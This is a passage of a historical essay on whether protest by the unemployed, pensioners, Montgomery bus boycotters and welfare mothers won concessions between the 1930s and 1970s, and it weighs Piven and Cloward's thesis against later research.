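Piven and Cloward argue that disruption works when elected leaders are unsure of their voters. A mayor with a safe majority can ignore a disturbance or send in the police. But when an economic collapse loosens voters' party loyalties, disorder is more dangerous to the mayor and beating the unemployed may lose votes too, so paying relief is safer. Once politics settles, leaders can take the concessions back. In the decision rule, electoral insecurity raises both E and R. Critiques such as *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* challenge their view that organization weakened the movement.

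Mayors had good reason to worry, since the unemployed were sometimes a majority of voters in the big industrial cities. In Seattle, the league of the unemployed claimed 12,000 members by the end of 1931. The city council was uneasy about the league's growing support, so it voted $500,000 for relief and let the league administer the money. By the spring of 1932, an estimated one-third of the city's voters belonged to the league, and it helped elect John Dore mayor by the largest margin in Seattle's history. Dore then took control of relief away from the league and threatened to turn machine guns on unemployed demonstrators.

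Private employers did not face elections. In March 1932, Detroit's councils led about 3,000 people to Ford's River Rouge plant in Dearborn to demand jobs, fuel and food. Ford had cut its payroll from about 128,000 to 37,000 in just over two years, so most of the marchers could not strike against it. The Dearborn police opened fire and killed four marchers.

Some elected leaders also chose repression. Coffey (2023) finds in *Build a Fence Around Los Angeles* that the city's business and political leaders often saw the organized unemployed as a threat. Many were employers and growers who needed a large supply of labor but feared it during mass unemployment, and they tried to discipline workers and sometimes to expel them. In February 1930, police used tear gas on 3,000 people outside the Los Angeles city hall. Piven and Cloward's thesis fits this case only if the city's leaders were more secure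 at the polls than Chicago's or Seattle's, which an analyst would need to show from earlier election results rather than from how the leaders responded.

### Did protest raise relief spending?

Relief spending rose from $71 million in 1929 to $171 million in 1931, but unemployment rose much faster, from 429,000 in October 1929 to about 9 million in October 1931. The number of jobless people grew about twentyfold, while relief spending grew less than two and a half times. This comparison exaggerates how far relief per unemployed person fell, because much of the relief in 1929 went to people who could not work, but spending clearly fell far behind need.

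Piven and Cloward put relief spending in 1932 at $317 million, or less than $27 for each of 12 million unemployed people. They also say spending rose by $71 million that year, which would give a total of $242 million, so one of the figures must be wrong. On either figure, most of the jobless got little or nothing. In New York City, relief averaged $2.39 a week in 1932 and reached only a quarter of the unemployed. Cincinnati gave families relief one week and cut them off the next, and paid no rent.

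Piven and Cloward rely on individual cases and do not compare cities with equally high unemployment. Their figures show that relief varied widely between cities. Detroit paid $3.60 a week for two adults, Baltimore gave an average of 80 cents a week in goods, and Atlanta gave white recipients 60 cents and black recipients less or nothing. Detroit had large protests but had also elected Frank Murphy as mayor in 1930 after he pledged to help the unemployed. Its relief costs rose from $116,000 in February 1929 to $1,582,000 two years later. The protests, the election and the collapse of the car industry could each explain part of that increase.

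In *Lower Class Insurgency and the Political Process* (1992), Kerbo and Shaffer used newspaper articles to track protests by the unemployed and the attitudes of elites from 1890 to 1940, and compared them with unemployment and with how contested elections were. Extensive protest began in 1930, three years before unemployment peaked. By then, elites had moved from lamenting unemployment to discussing aid programs, and elections had become competitive again. Kerbo and Shaffer conclude that hardship alone did not produce the protests and that the prospect of reform helped bring people out.

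This supports Piven and Cloward's emphasis on political instability, but it makes the effect of protest harder to measure. If some leaders were already considering aid, relief might have risen without any crowds, and the crowds may have formed partly because people expected more relief. The newspaper evidence also has gaps. Piven and Cloward note that the press generally avoided reporting food looting for fear of encouraging more, and carried little news of the depression itself until 1932.

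The sociologist Steve Valocchi re-examined Piven and Cloward's account in articles published in 1990 and 1993. According to Katz's summary, Valocchi found that the movement sometimes raised state and local relief spending and payments to individuals. The movement peaked in 1933 and then declined, partly because new federal programs improved some people's lives. Together with Kerbo and Shaffer's findings, this suggests that political openings helped protest start, while need determined how large the movement grew.

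The evidence that protest worked is strongest for individual cases in which officials refused a family relief, then paid after a crowd arrived. There is also reasonably good evidence that protest got some relief cuts canceled. Nobody has shown how much of the nationwide increase in relief came from protest.

### How bankrupt cities came to demand federal money

Even sympathetic mayors could not keep paying for relief, because tax revenue was collapsing as relief costs rose and investors were increasingly unwilling to buy city bonds. Chicago owed its teachers $20 million in back pay, and Boston had not paid its police for months. By early 1933, nearly a thousand local governments had defaulted on their debts.

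Piven and Cloward say local leaders brought their cities to the brink of fiscal collapse because they could not resist pressure from the unemployed. Their figures suggest this overstates the role of protest. Local governments cut spending on everything except relief by $966 million between 1931 and 1932, while relief grew by at most $146 million. Even if every extra dollar of relief had come out of other programs, the increase would explain only about 15 percent of those cuts. Falling tax revenue would have put most cities in trouble anyway, and Chicago's finances were in disarray before the depression began.

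Protest mattered more because it made ending relief dangerous. A bankrupt city could have stopped paying relief if its unemployed had stayed quiet. Atlanta and Chicago both tried deep cuts and reversed them. Mayors who could neither pay for relief nor safely end it turned first to their states for money. New York set up an emergency program in 1931 with an initial $20 million, and New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Wisconsin followed with their own emergency funds.

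The states could not cover the need either. In February 1932, Senator Robert La Follette Jr. asked mayors across the country about relief and their cities' finances, to support his bill for federal aid. Nearly all who replied said their cities were close to bankruptcy and pressed for federal help. In June, Cermak told a House committee that if Washington did not send $150 million for relief at once, it should be ready to send troops later. Chicago's leading bankers and industrialists also appealed to President Hoover for federal relief. The mayors and businessmen were now lobbying for much the same thing as the unemployed, who lacked their access to Washington.

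Congress at first rejected La Follette's bill. Later in 1932, Congress allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to lend states money for relief, but the loans were tiny compared with the need. The army drove jobless veterans out of Washington that same year. In November, Hoover lost the election to Franklin Roosevelt, whose support was concentrated in the big cities. In May 1933, Roosevelt signed a law that gave states $500 million for relief as grants rather than loans.

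## Votes, organizations and federal programs, 1933–1941

Federal relief moved many important decisions from city halls to Washington. A crowd could occupy a local relief office until officials paid, but Congress was far away and answered to voters across the country. Some groups therefore built national organizations, lobbied officials and tried to swing elections. The unemployed in Britain faced much the same problem, because the national government there was also taking control of relief from local authorities.

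### The veterans' bonus

In the spring of 1932 the Bonus Army, perhaps 20,000 First World War veterans, many jobless and some with families, camped in Washington to demand early payment of money Congress had promised them. A 1924 law had given them certificates that they could cash in 1945. The House passed a bill to pay them immediately, but the Senate rejected it by a wide margin. In July police shot two of the veterans dead, and the army cleared the camps with tear gas. The veterans went home without the money.

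Roosevelt also opposed early payment and vetoed it in 1935. In January 1936, with an election due that year, Congress overrode a second veto, and the government paid nearly $2 billion. The march can't have forced this directly, because three and a half years had passed. By then the large veterans' associations, which had members in almost every congressional district, were lobbying for the money. The money was due in 1945 anyway, so conceding mainly meant paying nine years early. The rout may have helped by winning the veterans sympathy, but it is hard to say how much.

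### A union for people on work relief

Most of the unemployed had no certificates to cash. Their main hope after 1935 was the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a federal agency that hired people from the relief rolls for public works. Richards reports that it provided an average of about two million jobs a year in its first five years, but that even at its peak it employed only about one in four of the unemployed.

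People on the WPA had an employer again, and the Workers Alliance of America set out to be their union. Socialists and other radicals founded it in 1935, and the Communist-led Unemployed Councils joined in April 1936. Richards puts its membership at the end of 1936 at 600,000, across 43 states. According to *Contesting the Status of Relief Workers during the New Deal* (2005), the WPA treated its workers partly as public employees and partly as people on public assistance, and this ambiguity gave the Alliance something to fight over. An employee can bargain over wages and dismissals rather than being expected to be grateful for aid.

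The Alliance organized strikes on WPA projects, but withholding labor gave it little leverage. The government had created the jobs because people needed work, so it lost little when a road project stopped. The Alliance had to pressure the president and Congress instead.

The Alliance's best result came after the 1936 election, when the WPA announced it would dismiss 475,000 workers. The Alliance brought nearly 3,000 elected delegates to Washington, and the administration raised the WPA's funding from $500 million to $655 million. Richards takes this account from the historian Franklin Folsom, who credits the Alliance with the increase, though nobody has shown what the administration would have done without the delegates. Congress decisively rejected the Alliance's much larger demand for $6 billion in relief. By September 1938 the Alliance drew only 500 delegates to its convention, and the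 WPA's deputy administrator declined an invitation to speak there. The Alliance dissolved in 1941.

### Disabled New Yorkers and relief jobs

Roosevelt's plan for the WPA left out about 1.5 million people whom officials classed as "unemployable", including disabled people, and sent them to local relief. On May 29, 1935, six disabled young adults went to New York City's Emergency Relief Bureau and asked to see its director. When aides told them to come back the following week, they refused to leave. *The League of the Physically Handicapped and the Great Depression* (Longmore and Goldberger, 2000) describes the campaign that followed. Many protesters had had polio, and several knew each other from special classes at school. They had trained for office work, but employers would not hire them.

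Three of the six held out until the ninth day. Officials first stopped food from reaching them, then fed them, and said they would not drag them out for fear of injuring them. Police arrested eleven people picketing outside, eight of them disabled. The judge convicted all eleven but suspended the sentences of the disabled defendants and sent the others to jail for five days. The authorities were clearly more reluctant to use force against disabled protesters or jail them. The protesters benefited from this reluctance even though they rejected the pity behind it, with slogans such as "We Don't Want Tin Cups. We Want Jobs".

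The sit-in grew into the League of the Physically Handicapped, which had about 300 members according to Stanford University News Service's *Scholar uncovers hidden history of people with disabilities*. In November 1935 the League picketed the WPA's New York office for three weeks, and the office's director, Victor Ridder, promised about forty jobs. One member believed Ridder hoped to end the protests by hiring the most active people, but more disabled people joined the picket line. In April 1936 Ridder acknowledged that disabled people made up about 5 percent of the city's adults but less than 1 percent of its WPA workers. Over the next year, the WPA hired about 1,500 disabled New Yorkers.

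The National Rehabilitation Association also pressed for this. In April 1935 it urged Roosevelt not to class all disabled people as unemployable, in a letter quoted in the National Park Service's *League of the Physically Handicapped* (2025). Roosevelt's own executive order allowed the WPA to hire disabled people who could work safely. Longmore and Goldberger also cite studies that found disabilities among more than a fifth of WPA workers, so officials in many places were already ignoring the ban. Still, New York's WPA had hired very few disabled people before the pickets and hired many soon afterwards, which suggests the League made a difference there.

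The League had much less success in Washington. In May 1936, thirty-five members rode overnight on a flatbed truck and occupied the WPA's headquarters for a weekend. Harry Hopkins, who ran the agency, met a few of them, refused their demand for 5,000 jobs and told them to bring proof of discrimination. They sent a ten-page report, to which Roosevelt apparently never replied. When the WPA cut its workforce in 1937, more than 600 disabled New Yorkers lost their jobs, and another trip to Washington did not win the jobs back. By then the League's most active leaders had moved into civil service careers, and the remaining members were quarreling over Communism. The League seems to have dissolved in 1938.

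### The British standstill of 1935

Britain's National Unemployed Workers' Movement, whose membership reached about 100,000, faced a much more hostile government. In 1931 the government cut unemployment benefit by 10 percent and made 852,000 claimants undergo a means test covering their whole family. Police beat people on the movement's hunger march to London the next year, and the courts jailed most of the movement's national leaders. Richards shows that the unions' national federation gave the movement almost no help and repeatedly refused to let it affiliate.

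The movement survived partly by representing individual claimants. It set up a legal department in 1929, and by 1932 it was handling nearly half of the appeals that reached the national umpire on unemployment insurance. The state eventually required anyone who appealed to belong to either a union or the movement. This partly solved the movement's free-rider problem, because claimants without a union had to join it to appeal.

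A new law then put relief for many of the unemployed under a national board, which introduced a single scale of payments in January 1935. The scale cut the income of many families in places such as South Wales, where local committees had been more generous. About 100,000 people marched in the Rhondda valley that month, and much larger demonstrations followed across South Wales on February 3. Within days the government suspended the new scale. Under this "standstill", claimants received the old local rate or the new national one, whichever was higher.

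Richards regards the standstill as the movement's clearest victory, and the timing supports him, but the movement did not win it alone. The crowds of February 3 were about three times its national membership, so most of the marchers must have come from outside it. In that region the miners' union and the unemployed movement were practically the same thing. The government also faced a general election, which it held that November.

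The government's reforms had also made the protest easier to organize. A national payment scale cut payments in many towns in the same week and gave everyone the same people to blame. Local committees could have made the same cuts one at a time with much less trouble. Richards notes, however, that an earlier reform had removed the local relief boards, which had been convenient targets.

### Did organization weaken the unemployed?

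Piven and Cloward blame the Workers Alliance for the American movement's decline and argue that it "did not win as much as it could, while it could". In their account, relief officials set up formal grievance procedures and hired some of the movement's leaders, and local groups stopped making scenes in relief offices. People had joined mainly because those scenes won benefits on the spot, so the Alliance lost members. Meanwhile, its leaders wrote constitutions and drafted laws that Congress would not pass.

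*Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique in the magazine Dissent, questions how much disruption won. Relief spending rose in cities across the country, and many of those that spent the most do not appear in Piven and Cloward's account of protest. In "Middletown", the sociologists' name for Muncie, Indiana, relief costs rose by 600 percent between 1929 and 1933 without any protest. After the large demonstrations of March 1930, relief fell for four months, as it did every spring. These figures show that relief could rise without protest, though protest may still have raised it further in cities such as Chicago.

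The critique also points out that Communists had planned the March 1930 demonstrations in detail, so disruption and organization are not opposites. But it partly agrees about the Alliance, because a national membership organization was poorly suited to people who came and went every few months. Local groups would probably have served them better.

Richards uses Britain to challenge the idea that organization makes a movement less militant. The British movement adopted a new constitution and strengthened its headquarters in 1929, yet some of its biggest and most violent confrontations came in 1932 and 1935. Richards adds that Piven and Cloward never consider how continued militancy would have harmed people whom the police were already beating.

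The British evidence is weaker than it looks because headquarters still largely followed the branches and the British government had no wish to hire the movement's leaders. American leaders had a sympathetic president and a relief bureaucracy with posts to offer. Friendly officials may have done more than central organization to quiet the American movement, but a comparison of only two countries cannot separate their effects.

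The recession of 1937–38 offers some support for Piven and Cloward. Unemployment rose from about 14 to 18 percent, and there were small demonstrations around the country, but the Alliance had not called them. If it had declined only because people were finding work, the recession should have revived it. But in Michigan, the United Automobile Workers had taken over much of the organizing and was keeping laid-off workers as members. Richards, following the historian James Lorence, counts this as a lasting gain because formerly unemployed auto workers helped the union win recognition at Ford in 1941, but the gain went only to people whom the factories rehired.

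### The Townsend clubs

Old people could not expect to be hired again. *The Industrial Scrap Heap* (Ciafone 2025) shows that workers and organizers in the early twentieth century argued for old-age pensions by saying that new machinery was pushing older workers out of industry. The campaign for pensions became a mass movement after Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, published eight letters in a local newspaper between September 1933 and February 1934.

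Townsend wanted the government to pay everyone over 60 a pension on condition that they spent it within the month. The usual version of the plan offered $200 a month and required recipients to give up paid work. Brownlee, reviewing a book on the movement by the sociologist Edwin Amenta, notes that even Townsend's original figure of $150 was more than the median family's income. Paying $200 a month to all of the roughly 10 million Americans over 60 would have cost about $24 billion a year, around a third of the country's output. But the plan also promised to help younger people, because retirement would open up jobs and the spending would help local shops. History News Network attributes the plan's appeal to this mixture of self-interest and altruism.

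Supporters formed clubs that met often, collected donations and worked in elections. There were about 1,000 clubs at the end of 1934. By early 1936 there were about 8,000, with 1.5 million members, according to *What Drives Progressive Policy?* (Amenta and Elliott 2019).

Congress rejected the Townsend plan and in August 1935 passed the Social Security Act, which created two much cheaper programs. Old Age Assistance shared the cost of state pensions for elderly people in need. Old Age Insurance, now usually called Social Security, was to pay retired workers out of payroll taxes, but monthly benefits did not begin until 1940. Roosevelt had appointed the committee that designed the act in June 1934, when the Townsend movement was still small, so the clubs did not originate it. The elections that November gave him a more sympathetic Congress. The movement's influence is easier to test in the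 states, which decided how generous Old Age Assistance would be.

### Political mediation

In Amenta's theory of political mediation, a protest tactic succeeds only where it fits the political conditions. *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest* (2006), which applies the theory to the Townsend movement in California, argues that a large membership and limited protest are enough where politics are favorable. Elsewhere a movement needs what Amenta calls assertive action, which threatens politicians' control over who holds office or what becomes law. The movement can back rival candidates, for example, or put its demand to voters in a ballot initiative. In Colorado in 1936, a different pension group won an initiative that guaranteed $45 a month to people over 60. That was more than twice the national average payment under Old Age Assistance in 1940.

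The theory predicts that neither approach will work in some states. Southern states kept most black citizens from voting, so politicians there had little to fear from the poor. In states run by patronage parties, leaders preferred giving jobs and favors to individual supporters over giving pensions to everyone.

Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005), in *Age for Leisure?*, tested the theory on Old Age Assistance in the states in the 1930s and 1940s and on a 1939 Senate vote for generous pensions. They controlled for public opinion, because popular support for pensions could have produced both strong clubs and high payments. Their results supported the theory.

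Amenta and Elliott analyzed the states again, using a method for finding combinations of conditions. Each state gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets each condition. Its score for a combination is its lowest score on any of the conditions in it, since a state has to meet them all. If the combination is enough to produce generous pensions, a state's pension score should be at least as high as its combination score. The scores below are invented.

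| State | Strong movement | Democrats in power | No barriers to voting or patronage parties | Combination | Generous pensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

States A, B and C fit the claim. State D counts against it, because it met every condition but pensions stayed low. An ordinary regression usually estimates each condition's separate effect, whereas this method can show that a strong movement achieves little in a state like C.

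Amenta and Elliott examined the states at two dates and found some support for each of three explanations for generous programs. Either a reforming government or a social movement could start a generous program, which could then last by building its own support. The method does not measure how many dollars the clubs added to a pension, and with fewer than fifty states, a few unusual cases can matter a lot. Most of the states that were generous early on were in the West, where the Townsend clubs had also started, so something else about western politics might explain part of the pattern.

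The movement also kept pensions on the national agenda. In 1939 a Senate bill for a widespread pension of $40 a month failed, but Congress raised the maximum federal contribution to each Old Age Assistance pension from $15 to $20. Congress never adopted the clubs' plan, and their members got a fraction of the $200 they had asked for.

### How pensions created pension voters

Pensions also changed who voted. In *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy*, Ternullo (2022) measured how much more turnout rose between the 1932 and 1940 presidential elections in counties with many old people than in counties with few. She then checked whether this gap was wider in states that had expanded Old Age Assistance the most. An average increase in the payment per person raised turnout in counties with many old people by 0.93 percentage points. Covering more people without paying them more had no effect.

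The increase in turnout is small, and county figures cannot show who voted. Even a small increase is striking, though, because Old Age Assistance was a humiliating program in which caseworkers looked into applicants' private lives. Pensioners did not necessarily reward the party that paid them. Ternullo found that the expansion reduced Roosevelt's vote in Republican-leaning counties, apparently by bringing more elderly Republicans to the polls.

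Social Security had a much larger effect once most retired people received it. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell shows that older Americans were not especially active in politics in the 1950s but became the most active age group as their benefits grew. The checks gave them money, free time and a reason to pay attention to Washington. Older people were also becoming healthier and better educated in the same years, which could explain much of the change, so Campbell's most persuasive evidence is about income. Richer people are usually more active in politics, but poorer pensioners, who depended most on Social Security, were more likely than richer ones to vote, donate or write to officials with the program in mind.

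Pensioners also reacted quickly to threats. In May 1981 President Reagan proposed a sharp cut in benefits for people who retired early. Letters and calls poured in, and eight days later the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against such a cut. Congress did reduce the program's costs in 1983, partly by raising the retirement age, but phased in the increase so slowly that it didn't affect anyone who had already retired.

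Pensioners have kept their political power for decades even though they cannot strike. They remain a stable group, whereas the unemployed leave theirs when they find work. A politician who cuts pensions also angers many younger voters, who have parents drawing pensions and expect to draw their own. Once the checks were arriving, pensioners only had to defend an existing program, which is easier than getting a new one through Congress.

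Retired people had help from people with jobs. McCarthy (2014) finds that unions played a critical part in building America's system of old-age security, although political institutions shaped how much they could achieve. Retired people can also say that they paid for their Social Security benefits through payroll taxes. That claim would be much weaker for someone who loses a job at 30 and never finds another.

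## The Montgomery bus boycott and the welfare rights movement, 1955–1975

Unlike pensioners, who could defend their benefits at the polls, few black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, could vote in 1955. But they paid most of the fares on the city's buses. On December 5 they stopped riding, four days after police arrested Rosa Parks, a seamstress and civil rights activist, for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. They stayed off the buses for 382 days, until a federal court order ended segregated seating. A decade later, mothers on welfare had no comparable payments to withhold, so they began by demanding benefits to which they were already legally entitled.

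### The bus company gave way and the city did not

*Martin Luther King's Constitution* (Kennedy 1989) estimates that at least 70 percent of the bus company's riders were black. It reports that about 40,000 of them, more than nine in ten, joined the boycott. In the boycott's first full month, the company's revenue was nearly 65 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *The Montgomery Decade That Changed the World*. In early January, the company told the city that it was losing up to 22 cents a mile and would close unless fares doubled. The city approved an increase the next day, according to the King Institute's *Montgomery City Lines faces shutdown; fare increase approved*.

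Martin Luther King Jr., a 26-year-old minister, led the Montgomery Improvement Association, which ran the boycott. In December he said that the boycott was 85 percent effective and that the bus company was losing about $3,000 a day, in remarks quoted by Black Quotidian. His estimate is plausible. More than 20,000 black residents normally took the bus to work, at ten cents each way, so losing 85 percent of them would cost the company about $3,400 a day.

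The MIA's first demands would have cost the company very little. The MIA wanted polite drivers, black drivers on mainly black routes, and a seating plan in which black passengers filled the bus from the back and white passengers from the front. Nobody would have to give up a seat, but the races would still sit apart. Mobile, Alabama, already used such a plan. The company's lawyer, Jack Crenshaw, insisted that it was illegal in Montgomery. He worried more about what black residents might demand next than about the seats, and warned that they would "go about boasting of a victory".

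By April 1956 the company had given in and told its drivers to stop enforcing segregation. The city then got a court order that forced the company to keep enforcing it. A group of white businessmen also negotiated with the MIA. King believed the two sides would have settled if the city commission had not been so stubborn, according to a memoir cited in *The Role of Law in the Civil Rights Movement* (1991).

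The three city commissioners had little reason to settle. The bus company bore most of the losses, and the commissioners answered to white voters. All three joined the White Citizens' Council, a segregationist group whose Montgomery chapter grew to 12,000 members by February 1956. Conceding would have hurt the commissioners more than enduring the boycott. The riders had leverage over the bus company because it stood to lose more by holding out than by conceding, but only the city and state could change the law.

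### The car pools

Most boycotters still had to get to work. Black taxi companies carried them for the price of a bus ticket until the city enforced a minimum fare of 45 cents. The MIA then asked for volunteer drivers and got about 150. Its transport committee sat up all night planning routes, and black mail carriers advised on the white neighborhoods where maids and cooks worked. Within days, there were 48 places to catch a ride in the morning and 42 for the trip home, according to American Heritage's *Rosa Parks Wouldn’t Budge* (2024). The fleet grew to more than 200 cars, or about 300 according to the King Institute's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*.

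Local cooks sold food to raise more than $500 a week for the car pools, and churches elsewhere bought station wagons. Some white women drove their maids to work, despite the mayor's objections. The car pools reduced the free-rider problem by making it much easier to take part in the boycott. A maid who supported it no longer had to choose between riding the bus and losing her pay.

The city tried to make the car pools too expensive to run. Police ticketed drivers, and members of the Citizens' Council pressed insurers to cancel coverage of the station wagons. Segregationists bombed King's house on January 30. In February, a grand jury indicted King and 89 others under a 1921 law against conspiring to hinder a business. A judge convicted King, but the trial put the boycott on the front page of the *New York Times* and brought in more support.

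The county prosecutor had thought a small fine would deter nobody and had wanted the bus company to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the boycott. The company refused, and the city waited until the autumn to seek one against the car pools. Kennedy considers that delay crucial, because the boycott probably could not have lasted much longer without the car pools. A judge granted the injunction on November 13, 1956, the day the US Supreme Court ruled against bus segregation.

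### What the boycott added to the lawsuit

The MIA's lawyer, Fred Gray, had filed the federal case, *Browder v. Gayle*, on February 1, two days after the bombing. On June 5, two of the three judges ruled that laws requiring segregated buses were unconstitutional. They suspended their order while the city appealed, so the boycott went on through the summer. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in November and rejected the city's last petition on December 17. The order reached Montgomery three days later. For the last five weeks of the boycott, people walked or shared rides privately because the injunction had shut down the car pools.

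Bus segregation would probably have become illegal within a few years even without the boycott. The lawsuit against it needed only four plaintiffs, and civil rights lawyers had wanted to bring one anyway. The Supreme Court had already extended its 1954 school ruling to beaches and golf courses, and a federal appeals court had ruled against bus segregation in South Carolina. In October, Montgomery's main newspaper predicted that the city would lose and called the case, rather than the boycott, the "critical development".

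*Social Movements and Social-Change Litigation* (2005) argues that neither the boycott nor the lawsuit would have desegregated the buses on its own. The boycott clearly needed the lawsuit. Claudette Colvin's case is the best evidence that the lawsuit also needed the boycott. Police arrested Colvin, then 15, on a bus nine months before they arrested Parks. *American Heritage* recounts that hopes of a legal challenge collapsed when her parents would not let her appear in court. In 1956, when tens of thousands of people were backing the cause, she became one of the four plaintiffs in the lawsuit.

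The boycott also encouraged people in other cities to ask for more. In June 1956, two weeks into a boycott in Tallahassee, Florida, the bus company offered first-come seating and black drivers on mainly black routes. This was almost exactly what Montgomery's boycotters had originally asked for. Time's *Battle of the Buses* reported that the Tallahassee leaders rejected the offer and demanded an end to segregation. In January 1957, King and other ministers began organizing the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which took mass protest to other cities. The Montgomery boycott had given them an organization and thousands of people who had kept up a protest for a year, which a court victory alone would not have done.

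### Mothers who claimed what the law owed them

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which began with the Social Security Act of 1935, paid cash mainly to single mothers. Many eligible families did not apply, and many recipients did not know what they could claim. Beginning in 1966, George Wiley, a chemist and civil rights organizer, brought local groups of recipients together in the National Welfare Rights Organization (NWRO). Johnnie Tillmon, a mother who had organized recipients in Los Angeles, became its first chair.

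The NWRO's most effective campaigns sought special grants, one-off payments for things such as beds, winter coats and school clothes. Organizers turned the official list of what a family was supposed to have into a form. Mothers ticked what they lacked, then went together to the welfare office and demanded it all. If officials stalled, the mothers sat down and stayed. As in the relief offices of the 1930s, officials could often pay on the spot. Written rules also supported the mothers' demands, which made it harder to call them unreasonable.

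These campaigns gave people a personal reason to join, because local groups helped their own members fill in the forms. But that reason disappeared once a family had its furniture. *Bread or Justice* (Bailis, 1974) found that groups in Massachusetts had to keep recruiting to replace members who drifted away. Governments could also remove the reason to join. In 1968, New York replaced most special grants in New York City with an automatic payment of $100 a year per person. Families who had never protested now got money too, but organizers could no longer attract members by promising them furniture.

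### What the courts protected

Lawyers for the poor, many of them paid by the federal antipoverty program, won several important cases. In *King v. Smith* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama rule that cut off a mother's aid if she was living with or regularly seeing a man. In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), it stopped states from making new residents wait a year for welfare.

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New Yorkers who had lost their welfare benefits before they could challenge the decision in person. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that officials had to offer a hearing before ending benefits. Repaying the money later was not enough, because a family with no other income might go hungry while it waited for an appeal. After the ruling, the government had to defend many cutoffs in advance instead of imposing them suddenly.

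Two weeks later, in *Dandridge v. Williams*, the Court allowed Maryland to cap a family's aid at $250 a month, regardless of the number of children. After the two rulings, it was harder for states to cut a family off welfare unfairly, but they could still set benefits too low.

In Nevada, protest and a legal claim still worked together. In early 1971 the state cut off or reduced aid to thousands of people, many without a hearing. *Storming Caesars Palace* (Orleck 2005) describes how Ruby Duncan, a mother on welfare in Las Vegas, and NWRO leaders brought thousands of marchers onto the Strip and into a casino, where gambling stopped. Two weeks later a federal judge ordered Nevada to restore the aid because it had denied people their right to a hearing. The march threatened the state's main industry, but the judge's legal reasons would have applied without it. The protest also made the cuts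 embarrassing, and the state might have taken longer to back down otherwise.

### Cloward and Piven's plan to enroll everyone

In "The Weight of the Poor", published in *The Nation* in May 1966, Richard Cloward and Frances Fox Piven proposed using unclaimed welfare benefits to force the creation of a federal guaranteed income. They argued that for every person on welfare, at least one more was eligible. They expected a drive to enroll these people to overwhelm welfare offices and strain city and state budgets. It would also divide the Democratic Party, which depended on both poor black voters and white voters who resented paying for welfare. They predicted that the party's national leaders would replace local welfare with a guaranteed income to hold the party together.

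Suppose a state and its cities pay half the cost of aid to 100,000 families who each receive $2,000 a year. If another 100,000 eligible families enroll, the state and cities' share doubles from $100 million to $200 million. A federal program could take over the whole cost, so mayors who had tried to keep people off welfare would want the federal government to support those people. Local governments had pleaded for federal relief in 1932 for much the same reason.

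The plan was legal and required no strike, since applicants would only claim benefits they were entitled to. Its weak point was the last step, because politicians facing a larger bill could also cut payments, tighten the rules or blame the recipients. Cloward and Piven were betting that Democrats would not risk alienating the poor.

Wiley wanted an organization that could negotiate like other interest groups, which put him at odds with Piven, according to U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Get Real*. The NWRO mostly organized people already on welfare. They were easier to find and had grievances a local group could settle, whereas a newly enrolled family might take its check and never come to a meeting. The NWRO never ran the enrollment drive on the scale Cloward and Piven had proposed.

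### The rolls grew, but a guaranteed income failed

The rolls grew anyway. Piven and Cloward report that the number of families on AFDC doubled from 745,000 in 1960 to 1.5 million in 1968, then doubled again to 3 million by 1972. Applications rose from 588,000 in 1960 to nearly 1.1 million in 1968, and the share that officials approved rose from 55 to 70 percent. Approvals therefore increased from about 320,000 to about 760,000. Most of the increase came from more people applying, but officials had also become more willing to approve applications.

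The National Welfare Rights Organization was only partly responsible for the growth of the welfare rolls. It had roughly 22,000 dues-paying members at its peak in 1969, and the rolls were growing before it existed. More families were headed by single mothers, lawyers were challenging restrictive rules, and antipoverty workers were telling people what benefits they could claim. Protest by recipients probably helped persuade others to apply, though nobody knows how many.

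The growth did help put a guaranteed income on the national agenda, but under a Republican president, Richard Nixon. In August 1969 he proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. It would also have helped low-paid working parents and required many adult recipients to accept work or training. The House passed versions in 1970 and 1971, but the Senate never did, and the plan failed in 1972.

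The NWRO fought the plan because it objected to the work rules and considered the payment far too low, demanding $5,500 instead. Its members in states such as New York already received much more than $1,600, but the plan would have more than doubled payments in the poorest southern states. The NWRO's opposition may have made it easier for some liberal senators to vote no. Conservatives had their own reasons to block the plan, including the fear that southern workers would refuse the lowest-paid jobs.

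*The Failed Welfare Revolution* (Steensland 2008) gives more weight to the distinction Americans made between people they thought deserved help and people they thought did not. Nixon's plan put working families and welfare mothers in the same program, which made many people see the workers as welfare recipients too. In 1972, Congress did guarantee an income to poor people who were old, blind or disabled, none of whom it expected to work.

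The NWRO went bankrupt in 1975. States rarely had to vote for deep cuts in AFDC, because inflation reduced the value of payments they did not raise. By the mid-1990s, the maximum payment in a typical state was worth about half what it had been in 1970, although food stamps made up for some of the loss. *Goldberg* did not help, since the falling value of payments did not remove any family from the rolls. In 1996, Congress replaced AFDC with fixed grants to the states and limited most families to five years of federally funded aid.

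### Did unrest expand welfare?

Piven and Cloward argued that officials expanded welfare to calm the black neighborhoods where riots broke out in the 1960s. Several researchers tested this by checking whether the welfare rolls grew more where there had been more rioting. Durman (1973), in *Have the Poor Been Regulated?*, found no such effect. Albritton (1979), in *Social Amelioration through Mass Insurgency?*, also found none and thought changes in federal law explained the growth better.

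These results are weaker evidence against the idea that riots expanded welfare than they look, because comparing cities could miss most of the effect. If riots in Detroit and Newark frightened Congress and federal officials into loosening the rules for everyone, the welfare rolls would also grow in cities that stayed calm. Isaac and Kelly (1981), in *Racial Insurgency, the State, and Welfare Expansion*, therefore looked at changes over time in the country as a whole and found that racial unrest did help expand welfare. However, their approach is limited because many other things changed in the same years and there is only one national series to study.

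In *Civil Disorder and the Welfare Explosion*, Schram and Turbett (1983) combined the two approaches and found evidence of a two-step process. Federal officials first responded to the riots by making welfare policy more generous. States then enlarged their rolls under the new policy, and the states with the most rioting enlarged them most. This would explain why a study that looked only for an immediate local response found none.

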